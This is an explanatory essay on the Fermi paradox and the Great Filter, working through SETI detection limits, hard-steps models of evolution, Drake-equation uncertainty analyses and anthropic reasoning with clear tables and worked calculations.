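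A laser aimed at us would appear as an unexpected bright line in a star's spectrum. Astronomers published spectra of 225,000 stars in the Henry Draper catalogue about a century ago and have recorded many more since. Neither this work nor dedicated laser searches have found a signal. Zuckerman expects that a full study of the old spectra would probably rule out deliberate optical beams from within several hundred light-years. The study would have to establish whether astronomers who were not looking for lasers would have noticed one. Astronomers have searched even less of the infrared.

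### How far away we could detect ourselves

The strength of a signal falls with the square of the distance:

S = EIRP ÷ (4πR²).

Here S is the power that arrives per square metre and R is the distance. EIRP is the power a transmitter would need to produce the same S if it radiated equally in all directions. Recent searches can detect a signal of about 10⁻²⁵ watts per square metre, according to Zuckerman. They could detect a one-megawatt transmitter that radiates in all directions only out to about a tenth of a light-year, less than a fortieth of the way to Proxima Centauri.

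Arecibo's radar also transmitted about a megawatt, but it concentrated the power in a narrow beam, which gave it an EIRP of about 10¹³ watts. The same searches could detect such a beam from about 300 light-years away if it pointed at us while we were listening at its frequency. The searches would therefore miss a copy of our civilisation around even the nearest star unless it aimed something like this radar at us.

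The Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope now under construction, should do much better. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* cites estimates that the telescope might detect a civilisation like ours up to 650 light-years away, and planetary radar from several thousand light-years. Zuckerman counts about 200,000 old, single, Sun-like stars within 650 light-years, or one in 100,000 of those in the Galaxy. If the Galaxy has fewer than about 100,000 civilisations like ours, spread evenly among such stars, we should expect less than one within that distance.

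### Probes in the Solar System

A small or inactive probe would be much harder to notice than a settlement on Earth. Wright and colleagues wrote that there had been little searching for alien machines in the Solar System. They also doubted that visitors would settle everywhere they could reach. For decades, humans have been able to cross the Earth within days, yet most places on it show no obvious sign of them.

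Zuckerman's argument from the absence of probes would be stronger with a survey that had a stated limit on how small an object it could have found. He thinks the best place to look would be high Earth orbit, where a probe could stay for a cosmically long time.

### What hard travel would explain

The difficulty of interstellar travel explains only some of this missing evidence, because civilisations confined to their own planetary systems could still have technology we could detect, as Haqq-Misra and colleagues point out.

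| What we have not found | What the searches make unlikely | Does hard travel explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visitors | lasting, conspicuous settlement of the Earth | yes |
| Galaxy-wide engineering | use of more than 85 per cent of the starlight in all but a few nearby galaxies | yes |
| Engineering around single stars | large, warm swarms around many nearby stars | no |
| Signals | strong signals from the observed stars, at the observed frequencies and times | no |

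The last two rows are only a small problem for the hard travel hypothesis so far, because the searches could have missed many civilisations. If much better searches also found nothing, something else would have to explain why civilisations confined to one star were absent or undetectable.

Finding a swarm of solar collectors around another star would count against the hypothesis that interstellar distances explain the empty sky, because a civilisation that could enclose its star could probably also travel to another one. Griffith and colleagues note that our solar panels fall short of surrounding the Sun by a factor of about 10¹⁷, while our most distant probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand.

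### What surveys of other planets could tell us

Haqq-Misra and colleagues calculated how many planets astronomers would have to examine to learn where the filter lies. If a fraction η of planets has a detectable feature, the chance of finding it on none of N planets is (1 − η)^N. Finding no life on 60 planets would therefore imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 5 per cent of such planets have life. LUVOIR, a 15-metre space telescope NASA was then studying, could have examined roughly 60 rocky planets in the habitable zones of their stars.

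If all 60 planets in the survey had life and none had detectable technology, at most about 5 per cent of planets with life would have technology. If none had detectable life or technology, Haqq-Misra and colleagues put the limit at 64 per cent, assuming that 5 per cent of planets have life, the highest share consistent with that result. If life is much rarer, the survey would put almost no limit on how often it leads to technology.

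| Planets with life | Living planets with technology | Planets to examine | Where the filter would probably be |
|---|---|---|---|
| common | common | about 50 | behind us, if there is one |
| common | rare | about 100 | in our recent past or near future |
| rare | common | about 300 | behind us, at the origin of life |
| rare | rare | about 3,000 | partly behind us, perhaps with more ahead |

Haqq-Misra and colleagues would celebrate if technology turned out to be common, because many other civilizations would have survived our stage of development. By Hanson's reasoning, it would still be bad news for our chances of expanding into space. Haqq-Misra and colleagues also suggest that if life were rare but usually led to technology, interstellar travel might be impossible. Alternatively, life might have started once and spread between the stars.

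The second row of the table is less alarming than it looks. The Earth has had an oxygen-rich atmosphere for about two billion years, but radio technology for little more than a century. If every such planet eventually had technology for 10,000 years, only about one in 200,000 would have it at any given time. A survey of 100 planets with life would almost certainly find no technology, and we could not tell from the survey whether technology had yet to appear on them or had already disappeared.

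## How unlikely our own evolution may have been

The argument's fourth premise is that the steps behind us were not improbable enough to explain the silence. Until astronomers can survey other planets with life, nearly all the evidence about those steps comes from the history of life on Earth, which is a biased sample because every observer lives on a planet where intelligent life evolved. As Bostrom points out, we would find ourselves on such a planet whether intelligent life evolves on a large share of suitable planets or on only one in a million billion, as long as there are enough planets for it to evolve on a few.

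The dates of the steps tell us more, though less than one might expect.

### Carter's coincidence

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter pointed out that humans had appeared about halfway through the Sun's lifetime of ten billion years. He found this odd because the time evolution takes to produce intelligent life and the lifetime of a star seem unrelated, so one could easily have been thousands of times longer than the other.

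As Mills and colleagues explain, Carter considered three possibilities. If intelligent life usually evolved much faster than stars age, we should have appeared when the Earth was young. If it usually took about as long as a star lasts, that would be a coincidence. Carter preferred the third possibility, that it usually takes far longer than a star like the Sun lasts. In that case, on nearly every planet, the star dies before intelligent life can evolve. Where intelligent life does evolve in time, it probably appears late in the star's life.

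### Five locks in one hour

A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time is much longer than a planet stays habitable. Hanson illustrated such steps with the example of someone who has one hour to open five locks, one after another, by trial and error. The chance of opening all five in time is about one in 10,000.

| Lock | Expected time, in hours | Average time in the successful attempts |
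|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01 | 0.0096 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Third | 1 | 0.20 |
| Fourth | 10 | 0.24 |
| Fifth | 100 | 0.24 |
| Time left over | | 0.24 |

The fifth lock is ten times as hard as the fourth, but in the successful attempts it takes no longer to open. If it were a million times harder still, successes would be a million times rarer, but the average time to open it in those successes would still be about a quarter of an hour.

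The reason is fairly simple. Suppose n hard steps must happen in order within a window of length W, and that step i has an expected waiting time of Tᵢ. The probability density for a wait of length t is

(1/Tᵢ) × e^(−t/Tᵢ), which is close to 1/Tᵢ when t is much shorter than Tᵢ.

Within the window, then, a hard step is about equally likely to happen at any moment once the previous step is complete. Multiplying the densities for all the steps gives a constant, so every way of dividing up the window is equally likely, whichever step is hardest. There are n waits plus the time left over, and each averages W ÷ (n + 1). The difficulty of the steps affects only the chance that a planet completes them all:

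chance of success ≈ Wⁿ ÷ (n! × T₁ × T₂ × … × Tₙ).

The time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable gives a rough estimate of n, the number of hard steps. Carter thought Earth would stay habitable for about another five billion years, which suggested only one or two hard steps. Later models put the end of complex life about one billion years away, which suggests four or five. Hanson counted seven to nine, mainly from the spacing of major changes in the fossil record. The time each step takes varies so much that none of these estimates is reliable. For example, with eight hard steps and a window of 5.5 billion years, one in five planets that completed all the steps would still have more than a billion years left.

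Some steps do not affect any of these dates. For example, a planet gets only one chance to form with the right mass around the right star, and a large part of the filter could lie there.

### Why life's early start is weak evidence

Life appeared on Earth soon after the oceans formed, but this may be weaker evidence that life starts easily than many people have thought. If several hard steps had to follow, life had to start early or we would not be here. Suppose there were four hard steps in a window of 5.3 billion years. Life would then begin within the first 200 million years on about 14 per cent of the planets that completed all four, even if its origin were almost impossible.

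Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, compared how well a fast and a slow origin of life predict life's early appearance on Earth. Microfossils 3.7 billion years old favour a fast origin by at least 3 to 1, and chemical traces from 4.1 billion years ago favour it by 9 to 1. A recent genetic study dates the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago, which raises the odds to 13 to 1. Kipping cautions that this date may be wrong and that Earth-like conditions may be rare.

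His calculation treats everything between the first life and us as a single step. If there were three hard steps after the origin of life, the same date would favour a fast origin by only about 7 to 1. Researchers also disagree about the period in which life could have started, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes the strength of the evidence as debated. Even a conclusive result would remove only the origin of life from the list of hard steps.

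### The candidates

Bostrom proposes two tests for a step that might account for much of the filter. It should have happened only once, and it should have taken a long time after its prerequisites were in place. Flight, sight and limbs fail the first test because they evolved several times. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans does badly on the second because it was quick by geological standards. Hanson's result implies that a long delay can help distinguish a hard step from an easy one, but not from a nearly impossible one.

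Most of the dates below come from *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021). The entry on photosynthesis follows *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions* (Watson, 2025).

| Step | When | Did it happen only once? |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | at least 3.8 billion years ago | as far as we know |
| Photosynthesis that releases oxygen | perhaps 2.9 billion years ago | yes, though other kinds evolved separately |
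| Complex cells, with a nucleus | 1.6 to 1.9 billion years ago | as far as we know |
| Sexual reproduction | at least 1.2 billion years ago | perhaps, but it may belong to the same step as complex cells |
| Multicellularity | many dates | no, more than 40 times, though animals arose once |
| Language and human intelligence | within about the last 200,000 years | among living species |

Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the past 500 million years, so language does better on the delay test than Bostrom's remark about *Homo erectus* suggests.

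*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two hardest steps were the genetic code and symbolic language. Genes are useless without the machinery that translates them into proteins, but an organism builds that machinery from instructions in its genes. The code and the machinery therefore had to become established together. Prokopenko and colleagues think language posed a similar problem. Such mutual dependence would explain why a step could be very hard, but they present the idea as a conjecture and do not estimate how often either step succeeds.

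### How rare the fossil dates suggest we are

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to estimate how hard four steps were: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and intelligence. They assumed that we don't know even roughly how long each step should take. They therefore considered waiting times from about five minutes, a rapid doubling time for bacteria, to ten billion billion years, and gave each power of ten in between the same prior probability.

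They then calculated how well each combination of waiting times predicts the dates in the fossil record. To correct for the selection effect, they divided by the chance that all the steps would happen before Earth became uninhabitable, since nobody studies fossils on planets where a step didn't happen in time. Very short waiting times predict the dates badly. For example, if a step took a billion years, its expected waiting time was almost certainly not 100 million years. But all very long waiting times predict the dates about equally well.

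The table gives the probability that an Earth-like planet's chance of producing intelligent life is below a given value, before and after taking the dates into account.

| Steps in the model | Chance below 1 in 100 | Below 1 in 10¹² | Below 1 in 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life, intelligence | 58 per cent before, 97 after | 34 before, 75 after | 6 before, 32 after |
| Life, complex cells, intelligence | 73 before, 99.8 after | 49 before, 94 after | 16 before, 70 after |
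| All four | 82 before, 99.97 after | 61 before, 99 after | 29 before, 89 after |

Much of this result comes from the assumptions. With all four steps included, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues gave a 61 per cent probability to odds below one in a trillion before they considered any fossil evidence. The dates count strongly against the view that every step was easy, but they fit a wait of a trillion years and one a million times longer equally well, so the most extreme figures depend on the longest wait the model allows.

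That limit would have to be very low to reverse the conclusion. In the three-step model, even a 10 per cent probability that more than one planet in ten succeeds would require every step to have an expected time of no more than 40 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonable, given how little anyone knows about how these steps happened. That seems right, but the same ignorance makes it hard to defend a limit of ten billion billion years. The section on the unknown odds of life discusses this choice of priors.

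Other evidence could change the result. A second, independent origin of life or of complex cells would show that the step was not extremely hard. Evidence that life began within about five million years of the Earth becoming habitable would show the same for the origin of life. The result would also fail under the self-indication assumption, the rule that our existence favours hypotheses with more observers like us, which a later section examines.

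The astronomer Charles Lineweaver objected in *A Lonely Universe* (Inference, 2022) that life elsewhere need not pass through the same steps as our ancestors. He compared the method to using the Great Vowel Shift, a change in English pronunciation, to predict when the same change will happen on other planets. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already addressed this objection, arguing that if there were a much easier route to intelligence, we would probably have taken it. Lineweaver still does not expect to find human-like intelligence elsewhere, because he thinks it is a peculiarity of one species.

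### Lost rivals and late oxygen

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They argue first that a step may only look unique. An ancient cell took in a photosynthetic bacterium, and its descendants include more than 500,000 species of land plants. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had separately acquired a similar partner some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three species with such partners are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly never have learned of them.

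A step may also have happened only once because the first success prevented others. Established microbes could have outcompeted any new form of life, and oxygen from photosynthesis destroyed the conditions in which life first arose. Modern humans may have similarly displaced the Neanderthals.

This leaves Carter's question of why we arrived so late. Mills and colleagues answer that the Earth could not have supported us much earlier. Its air contained at most traces of oxygen for the first 52 per cent of its history, and neither complex cells nor animals could have evolved without oxygen. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, humans need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88 per cent. The air reached such levels reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of the Earth's history had passed. On this view, complex cells and humans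 appeared fairly soon after they became possible.

Oxygen can't explain the timing of the photosynthesis that produced it. Mills and colleagues suggest other causes for that timing, such as cooling seas. Carter's selection effect could also apply to the buildup of oxygen. If planets usually take far longer to build up enough oxygen than they stay habitable, the few that manage it will tend to do so late, as the Earth did. Mills and colleagues accept that this would be a geological version of the hard-steps model. They cite models in which oxygen inevitably reaches modern levels once photosynthesis begins, but they don't claim to have refuted Carter. Their argument weakens the case that the steps in our evolution were hard, but it doesn't show that they were easy.

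Watson accepts that the environment caused long delays but still thinks some steps were hard. When he allowed for 1.5 billion years in which the environment prevented the next step, the best estimate fell from four hard steps to two or three, probably the origins of photosynthesis, complex cells and humans.

If Watson is right, astronomers may find planets with simple microbes but will almost certainly not find air that life has made rich in oxygen. If Mills and colleagues are right, such air should be common on older planets like the Earth. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it.

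### How much of the filter this leaves ahead

Fewer hard steps don't necessarily mean a smaller past filter, because each could be harder. The table applies the formula for the chance of success to 10²² planets that each stay habitable for 5.5 billion years. The one in 1,000 in the first row is only an example, because Mills and colleagues don't estimate p.

| Past steps | p | Civilisations that reach our stage | Highest likely q |
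|---|---|---|---|
| No hard steps, one planet in 1,000 succeeds | 10⁻³ | 10¹⁹ | 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Three, with expected times of 10¹² years | 2.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Three, with expected times of 10¹⁵ years | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 280,000 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three, with expected times of 6.5 × 10¹⁶ years | 10⁻²² | 1 | 1 |

If Mills and colleagues are right and suitable planets are common, nearly the whole filter must lie between our stage and visible expansion, whereas it could lie anywhere if Carter is right. Even three evolutionary steps that each take a trillion years on average, about 180 times as long as Earth stays habitable, would leave more than 14 of the 22 powers of ten unexplained.

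With more steps, each can be easier. Hanson suggested that nine steps, each with an expected time of about thirty billion years, could reduce the number of successes by a factor of 10¹⁸. But by the formula above, one planet in 1.6 trillion would complete all nine. A factor of 10¹⁸ would require expected times averaging about 130 billion years.

The estimates of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues would be more than enough to account for the whole filter. In their three-step model, p is below 10⁻²⁴ with 70 per cent probability. If p is that low, the empty sky is not evidence that we are in danger. But as Bostrom points out, we might still be, because improbable steps could lie both behind us and ahead of us.

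## What silence shows when the odds of life are unknown

Estimates of p, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, differ by more than twenty powers of ten. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that this ignorance undermines the warning in two ways. If life may be extremely rare, an empty sky should not surprise us much. To the extent that it does, we should mostly lower our estimate of how often life begins and hardly change our estimate of how long civilisations last.

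### Nine uncertain factors

The simplest example in "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" multiplies nine factors to get the chance of a civilisation arising at a given star. Each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 0.2. The average of each factor is 0.1, so multiplying the nine averages gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars. If we were certain of that figure, the chance of an empty galaxy would be e^(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

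Sandberg and colleagues instead drew the nine factors at random many times, and about 21 per cent of the galaxies were empty. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of draws with very high numbers account for most of it. If every factor is 0.2, for example, the galaxy has 51,200 civilisations. Half of all draws give an expected number below about nine, and a few low factors in one draw are enough to bring it below one.

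### The Drake equation with ranges instead of guesses

People who use the Drake equation usually multiply together a single guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues collected dozens of published results, which ranged from 0.0003 to 100 million detectable civilisations in the Galaxy, with nearly two-thirds above 100. They then calculated new results by drawing each factor at random from all the values published for it. The median of the new results was 100, but 30 per cent were below one civilisation per galaxy. About 10 per cent were below 10⁻¹⁰ per galaxy, which would probably make us alone in the observable universe.

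This shows only how much researchers disagree, so Sandberg and colleagues also chose ranges of their own.

| Factor | Range | Powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Stars that form each year | 1 to 100 | 2 |
| Fraction of stars with planets | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Habitable planets per system | 0.1 to 1 | 1 |
| Fraction of those on which life arises | almost 0 to 1 | 100 or more |
| Fraction of living planets with intelligence | 0.001 to 1 | 3 |
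| Fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.01 to 1 | 2 |
| Years they remain detectable | 100 to 10 billion | 8 |

Except for the origin of life, they treated every power of ten within a range as equally likely. For life they used the formula

fraction of planets with life = 1 − e^(−λVt),

where λ is the rate at which life starts per unit of volume and time, V is the volume of suitable chemicals, and t is the time available. The time might vary by three powers of ten. The volume might vary by twenty or more, since life could perhaps start anywhere in an ocean, or only in a thin film of concentrated chemicals near a source of heat.

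The rate λ is the most uncertain of the three. If life needs a long molecule to come together by chance, each extra part makes the event many times less likely, so modest uncertainty about the length produces enormous uncertainty about the rate. Sandberg and colleagues gave the example of a medium-sized protein, which would take more than 10²⁰⁰ times the age of the universe to find its folded shape by random search. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured those that do, but no such selection had happened before life began.

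"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" concludes that the expected number of times life starts on a habitable planet, λVt, is uncertain by at least 200 powers of ten. In its model, the power of ten follows a bell curve centred on zero, which means one start per planet, with a standard deviation of 50. In about half of the model's random draws, most habitable planets have life, and in nearly all the others almost none do.

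With these ranges, the average is 27 million civilisations per galaxy, but the median is 0.32. There is a 52 per cent chance that the expected number is below one, and a 38 per cent chance that it is below 10⁻¹⁰.

The 38 per cent depends entirely on the range for life's origin. If every habitable planet had life and all the other factors took their lowest values, there would still be one civilisation for every 100,000 galaxies, far too many for us to be alone in the observable universe. When Sandberg and colleagues set every factor except life's origin to the most optimistic value in the literature, they still found a 32 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

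### What the failed searches add

All these figures leave out the silence itself. To include it, Sandberg and colleagues lowered the probability of each combination of factors, and lowered it more the worse that combination predicted what we observe. They did this separately for four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | Median civilisations per galaxy | Chance of fewer than one per galaxy | Chance of fewer than 10⁻¹⁰ | Median fraction of planets with life | Median lifetime, in years |
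|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 52 per cent | 38 per cent | 0.64 | 1 million |
| No civilisation at 1,000 sampled stars | 0.19 | 53 | 39 | 0.09 | 860,000 |
| None within 59 light-years | 0.0048 | 57 | 42 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 450,000 |
| No galaxy-wide engineering in 100,000 galaxies | 10⁻¹⁵ | 66 | 54 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 900,000 |
| No settlement of our part of the Galaxy | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 99.6 | 85 | 3 × 10⁻³⁸ | 1 million |

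Searches of nearby stars do little to change the estimates by Sandberg and colleagues, because such searches rule out only a galaxy crowded with civilizations. The survey of 100,000 galaxies would have changed the estimates more if Sandberg and colleagues had not allowed a 50 per cent chance that galaxy-wide engineering is impossible.

The absence of settlers has by far the largest effect. Lumina, which makes the modelling software Analytica, rebuilt the whole calculation but could not reproduce this row of the table. A simple assumption comes close, however. If any civilisation in the Galaxy's history would have spread to the Earth, the chance of finding it unsettled is e^(−number of civilisations so far). Over ten billion years, the ranges above then give a median of about 10⁻³⁹ for the fraction of planets with life, compared with 3 × 10⁻³⁸ in the table.

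That assumption is the weak point of the 99.6 per cent figure. Sandberg and colleagues acknowledged that we might see nothing for a reason that applies to every civilisation, such as the difficulty of interstellar travel (discussed in a later section). In the simple version of the calculation, someone who at first thought such a reason as likely as not would end up putting the chance that the Galaxy has fewer than one other civilisation at only about two in three.

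### Why the update falls on the origin of life

Across the table, the median for life's origin falls by up to 37 powers of ten, but the median lifetime never falls by much more than half. Sandberg and colleagues inferred that "the low-probability term is likely in the past" and that the silence is "only very weak evidence about whether we will soon go extinct".

A smaller example shows how this happens. Suppose there are 10²² planets, and write p as 10^(−a) and q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage expands visibly, as 10^(−b). Let a be anywhere from 0 to 100 and b anywhere from 0 to 8, with all values equally likely. For the sky to be empty, a + b must be at least about 22. Since b is at most 8, a must be at least 14. Excluding combinations that total less than 22 raises the average of a from 50 to 59, but the average of b only from 4 to 4.07.

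If we swapped the two ranges, the same silence would lower q by about nine powers of ten and leave p almost unchanged, so the result depends on which step we know least about. Sandberg and colleagues note that their conclusion can change if the uncertainty about past steps is less than about seven powers of ten, or if the fraction of civilisations that become detectable is "radically uncertain".

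The exception for detectability matters more for the warning about extinction. The settlement row depends on how many civilisations have ever arisen, regardless of how long each one lasted, so the median lifetime could not have changed. The factor closest to q is the fraction that become detectable, which the model sets at 1 per cent or higher. In effect, Sandberg and colleagues gave no probability to a future filter of twenty powers of ten. They took the 1 per cent from published guesses and admitted that there were no clear arguments for any particular range.

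One reason to give q a much wider range comes from Sotos's model of biotechnology. In it, the share of civilisations that survive falls from 90 per cent to about one in 10²² when the yearly risk multiplied by the years of exposure rises from 0.1 to 51. Uncertainty of less than three powers of ten about the danger therefore becomes uncertainty of 22 powers of ten about survival. But a future filter has to work on civilisations that differ in biology, politics and luck, while the chemistry that might make life rare is the same everywhere. It seems reasonable to be more uncertain about the origin of life than about q, without ruling out a tiny q in advance.

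The exception for past steps would apply if we found life that had started independently on Mars. The range for life's origin would then shrink to a few powers of ten, and the other past factors in the model are too narrow to make up for it. The silence would start to be evidence against our survival, as Bostrom said. When Lumina modelled a similar discovery on Saturn's moon Titan, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy fell from 48.5 to 6.6 per cent.

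The filter could still be behind us, at a step after life began. Sandberg and colleagues used a range of only three powers of ten for the chance that life evolves intelligence, but they thought the true uncertainty was much larger. The earliest life probably used RNA both to store information and to drive its chemical reactions. If the change from that to a genetic code like ours is extremely rare, many planets could have microbes that never evolve into anything complex.

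### Two priors that give opposite answers

Verendel and Häggström tested Hanson and Bostrom's claim that finding extraterrestrial life would be bad news. They split p into r, the chance that a planet develops simple life, and s, the chance that simple life leads to a civilisation like ours. The probability of an empty sky is then

(1 − rsq)^N,

where N is the number of planets. If we found microbes on a randomly chosen planet, we would also have to multiply the probability of each combination of values by r, and if we found a civilisation at our level, by rs.

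The result depends on the prior, the probability they gave to each combination before considering any evidence. In two of their priors, r, s and q can each be anything from 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to 1, with every power of ten equally likely. One prior treats the three as independent, while the other makes them always equal, because some universes may be good at producing complexity of every kind and others bad at it. With 10²² planets, the average value of q is as follows.

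| Evidence | Independent values | Equal values |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Empty sky | 0.0042 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Empty sky, and microbes on one planet | 0.0035 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Empty sky, and one civilisation at our level | 7 × 10⁻²² | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

If the values of q, r and s are independent, we can learn almost nothing about q from the silence alone, because r or s could easily be small enough to explain it. Finding microbes elsewhere would show that r is not tiny, which would make a small q slightly more likely. Finding a civilisation at our level would show that s is not tiny either, so only a small q could explain the silence.

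If the three values are equal, the silence alone implies that our chances of expanding are very poor. The product of the three has to be about 10⁻²² or less, so each must be below about 5 × 10⁻⁸. Finding microbes would suggest that the shared value is near the top of that range, which would raise the average of q about a hundredfold. Our chances would then look better than before the discovery, but still very poor.

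Verendel and Häggström considered the equal values "a bit too extreme", but they proved that the reversal still occurs after mixing in a small share of a prior that allows every combination. Some correlation is plausible, but it is hard to see why the chemistry of RNA should have much to do with whether a civilisation survives its own weapons. Sandberg and colleagues examined two concrete causes of correlation, life spreading between planets and gamma-ray bursts sterilising many at once, and found that neither changed their results much. The independent prior therefore seems the better starting point. It supports Hanson and Bostrom's view of what a discovery would mean, and Sandberg and colleagues' view that the silence means little without such a discovery.

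### How wide the range should be

*The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth* (2008) explains why it is a mistake to use a uniform prior, which treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely, for the chance of life on a planet. Under that prior, the chance is as likely to be between 0.49 and 0.51 as below 0.02. Someone who claims to know nothing would then be almost certain that the chance is not as low as one in a million. Verendel and Häggström, who also tried a uniform prior, made the same objection. It implies a probability of only 10⁻⁵⁰ that the chance of life is below 10⁻⁵⁰, although life might well depend on a long RNA molecule forming by accident.

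But Lumina called the range that Sandberg and colleagues used "implausibly large" and tried much narrower alternatives. When the fraction of habitable planets with life was fixed at 16 per cent, the chance that we are alone in the Galaxy was 17 per cent. With a spread of values that averages 9 per cent, it was 23 per cent. An empty galaxy would not be very surprising in either case.

An empty observable universe would be surprising under either alternative. The other factors can't bring the expected number of civilisations below one per 100,000 galaxies, so there would be practically no chance that we are alone in it. Anyone who thinks that civilisations can cross between galaxies, or rebuild them in ways we could see, would then face the paradox again. To avoid it, they would have to take seriously the possibility that life starts on fewer than about one habitable planet in 10¹⁰, and probably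 far fewer.

The exact width of the range matters less than its shape. In its main version, Lumina got a 48 per cent chance of being alone in the Galaxy instead of 52, probably because it measured the spread of 50 in natural logarithms, which makes it about 22 powers of ten. Cutting the spread by more than half thus hardly changes the result for the Galaxy, and lowers the chance of being alone in the observable universe only from 38 to about 27 per cent. When Lumina changed the shape by giving λ, V and t separate ranges, as Sandberg and colleagues do in another version of their model, the chance of being alone in the Galaxy rose to 84 per cent.

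This way of treating ignorance is also biased toward concluding that we are alone. The fraction of planets with life cannot exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so widening the range mostly adds very small values. If chemists proposed a new way for life to start, life should seem more likely. But someone who treated the proposal only as further uncertainty and widened the range would conclude that we are more likely to be alone.

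Lacki (2016) went much further than Sandberg and colleagues in *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*. His prior for the chance that intelligence evolves at a suitable site extends down to 10 to the power of −10¹²². An exponent between −10 and −100 is roughly as likely as one between −100 and −1,000, and so on. This gives a probability of nearly 99 per cent to values below one in 10²² before we have looked at the sky. With this prior, the silence is almost exactly what we should expect, but mainly because the prior extends so far down.

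### Empty, but for which reason?

A broad prior can imply a nearly empty universe without placing the filter in the past. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) started from an example by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. Someone adds an unknown chemical to a long row of beakers of water. It will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or in almost none, because only by coincidence would small differences between the beakers determine whether it dissolves.

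They applied this to places where a civilisation might live. If x is the rate at which civilisations appear in empty places divided by the rate at which existing ones disappear, the occupied fraction settles at

F = x ÷ (1 + x).

Suppose that x could be anywhere from 10⁻³⁰ to 10³⁰, with every power of ten equally likely. The chance that between 10 and 90 per cent of places are occupied is then only about 3 per cent. In nearly all other cases, the universe is almost full or almost empty, and Kipping and Lewis thought that our observations rule out a full one.

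But x is small if civilisations rarely appear or if they die out quickly. Kipping and Lewis therefore noted that their result is compatible with a Great Filter at any position. Sandberg and colleagues could place the filter in the past only because they gave the origin of life and the lifetime of civilisations separate ranges, and made the first range far wider.

Our own existence might narrow that range. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* summarises an argument by Whitmire that life on Earth is evidence that life starts easily. If a coin lands heads ten times, we judge whether it is fair by how likely that result was beforehand, which is about one in a thousand for a fair coin and certain for a two-headed one. Whitmire would judge the origin of life on Earth in the same way. If he is right, our existence rules out most of the very low values, much as microbes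 on Titan would, and the statistical objection to the warning becomes much weaker.

Kipping and Lewis instead called our existence a "completely useless datum" because nobody could have observed the alternative. Verendel and Häggström also left our existence out of their calculation, but noted that whether to do so depends on the unsettled choice between the self-sampling and self-indication assumptions. The next section covers that choice.

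### A later calculation with a narrower range

Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, let the average time before life starts vary by only four powers of ten, from a million to ten billion years. In their model, planets pass at random from no life to primitive life, then intelligent life, then a "Space Age" in which their inhabitants send and receive signals. Planets can also fall back to an earlier stage. The average length of the Space Age ranges from 10 to 10,000 years. Spahn and Teufl calculated the chance that a signal from within 500 light-years would have reached us in the roughly 65 years we have been listening.

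For each of several assumptions about how many stars have a habitable planet, they tried 100,000 random combinations of values. The median chance of contact was below 7 per cent when 10 per cent of stars had a habitable planet, and below 42 per cent when 60 per cent did. When they kept only the combinations in which a planet took about as long as the Earth did to reach its Space Age, the median fell below 6 per cent, even when 60 per cent of stars had a habitable planet.

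The combinations that made silence likely, with a chance of contact of 5 per cent or less, were mostly those where life started and developed slowly. But they also tended to have short-lived civilisations and frequent extinctions of all life on a planet. Silence is therefore some evidence about how long civilisations last when the range for life's start spans four powers of ten rather than a hundred or more.

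Spahn and Teufl's model is less useful for explaining why nobody has settled the Galaxy, because its civilisations never travel. In their main example, a Space Age lasts 1,000 years on average and the chance of contact is 23 per cent. If the rest of the Galaxy resembled our neighbourhood, it would contain about 13,000 such civilisations at any one time. As in Crawford's example, missed signals would not explain why none of them ever reached the Earth.

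## Our own existence and early date as evidence

If our existence is evidence that civilisations like ours are common, more of the filter must lie ahead of us. Whether it is depends on how we should reason from the fact that we are here to ask.

Most of the debate is between two rules. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we had been randomly drawn from our reference class, the group of observers we count ourselves among.

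Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a hundred if it lands tails. Each person wakes up alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. You are one of them and find yourself in room 7.

| Rule | Chance of tails before you see the number | Chance of tails after you see it |
|---|---|---|
| SIA | 91 per cent | 50 per cent |
| SSA | 50 per cent | 9 per cent |

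Under SIA, waking up favours tails by ten to one, because tails creates ten times as many people. Learning that you are in room 7 then returns the odds to even, because each outcome puts exactly one person in that room. Under SSA, waking up is no evidence, but being in room 7 favours heads by ten to one, because one person in ten is in that room after heads and only one in a hundred after tails.

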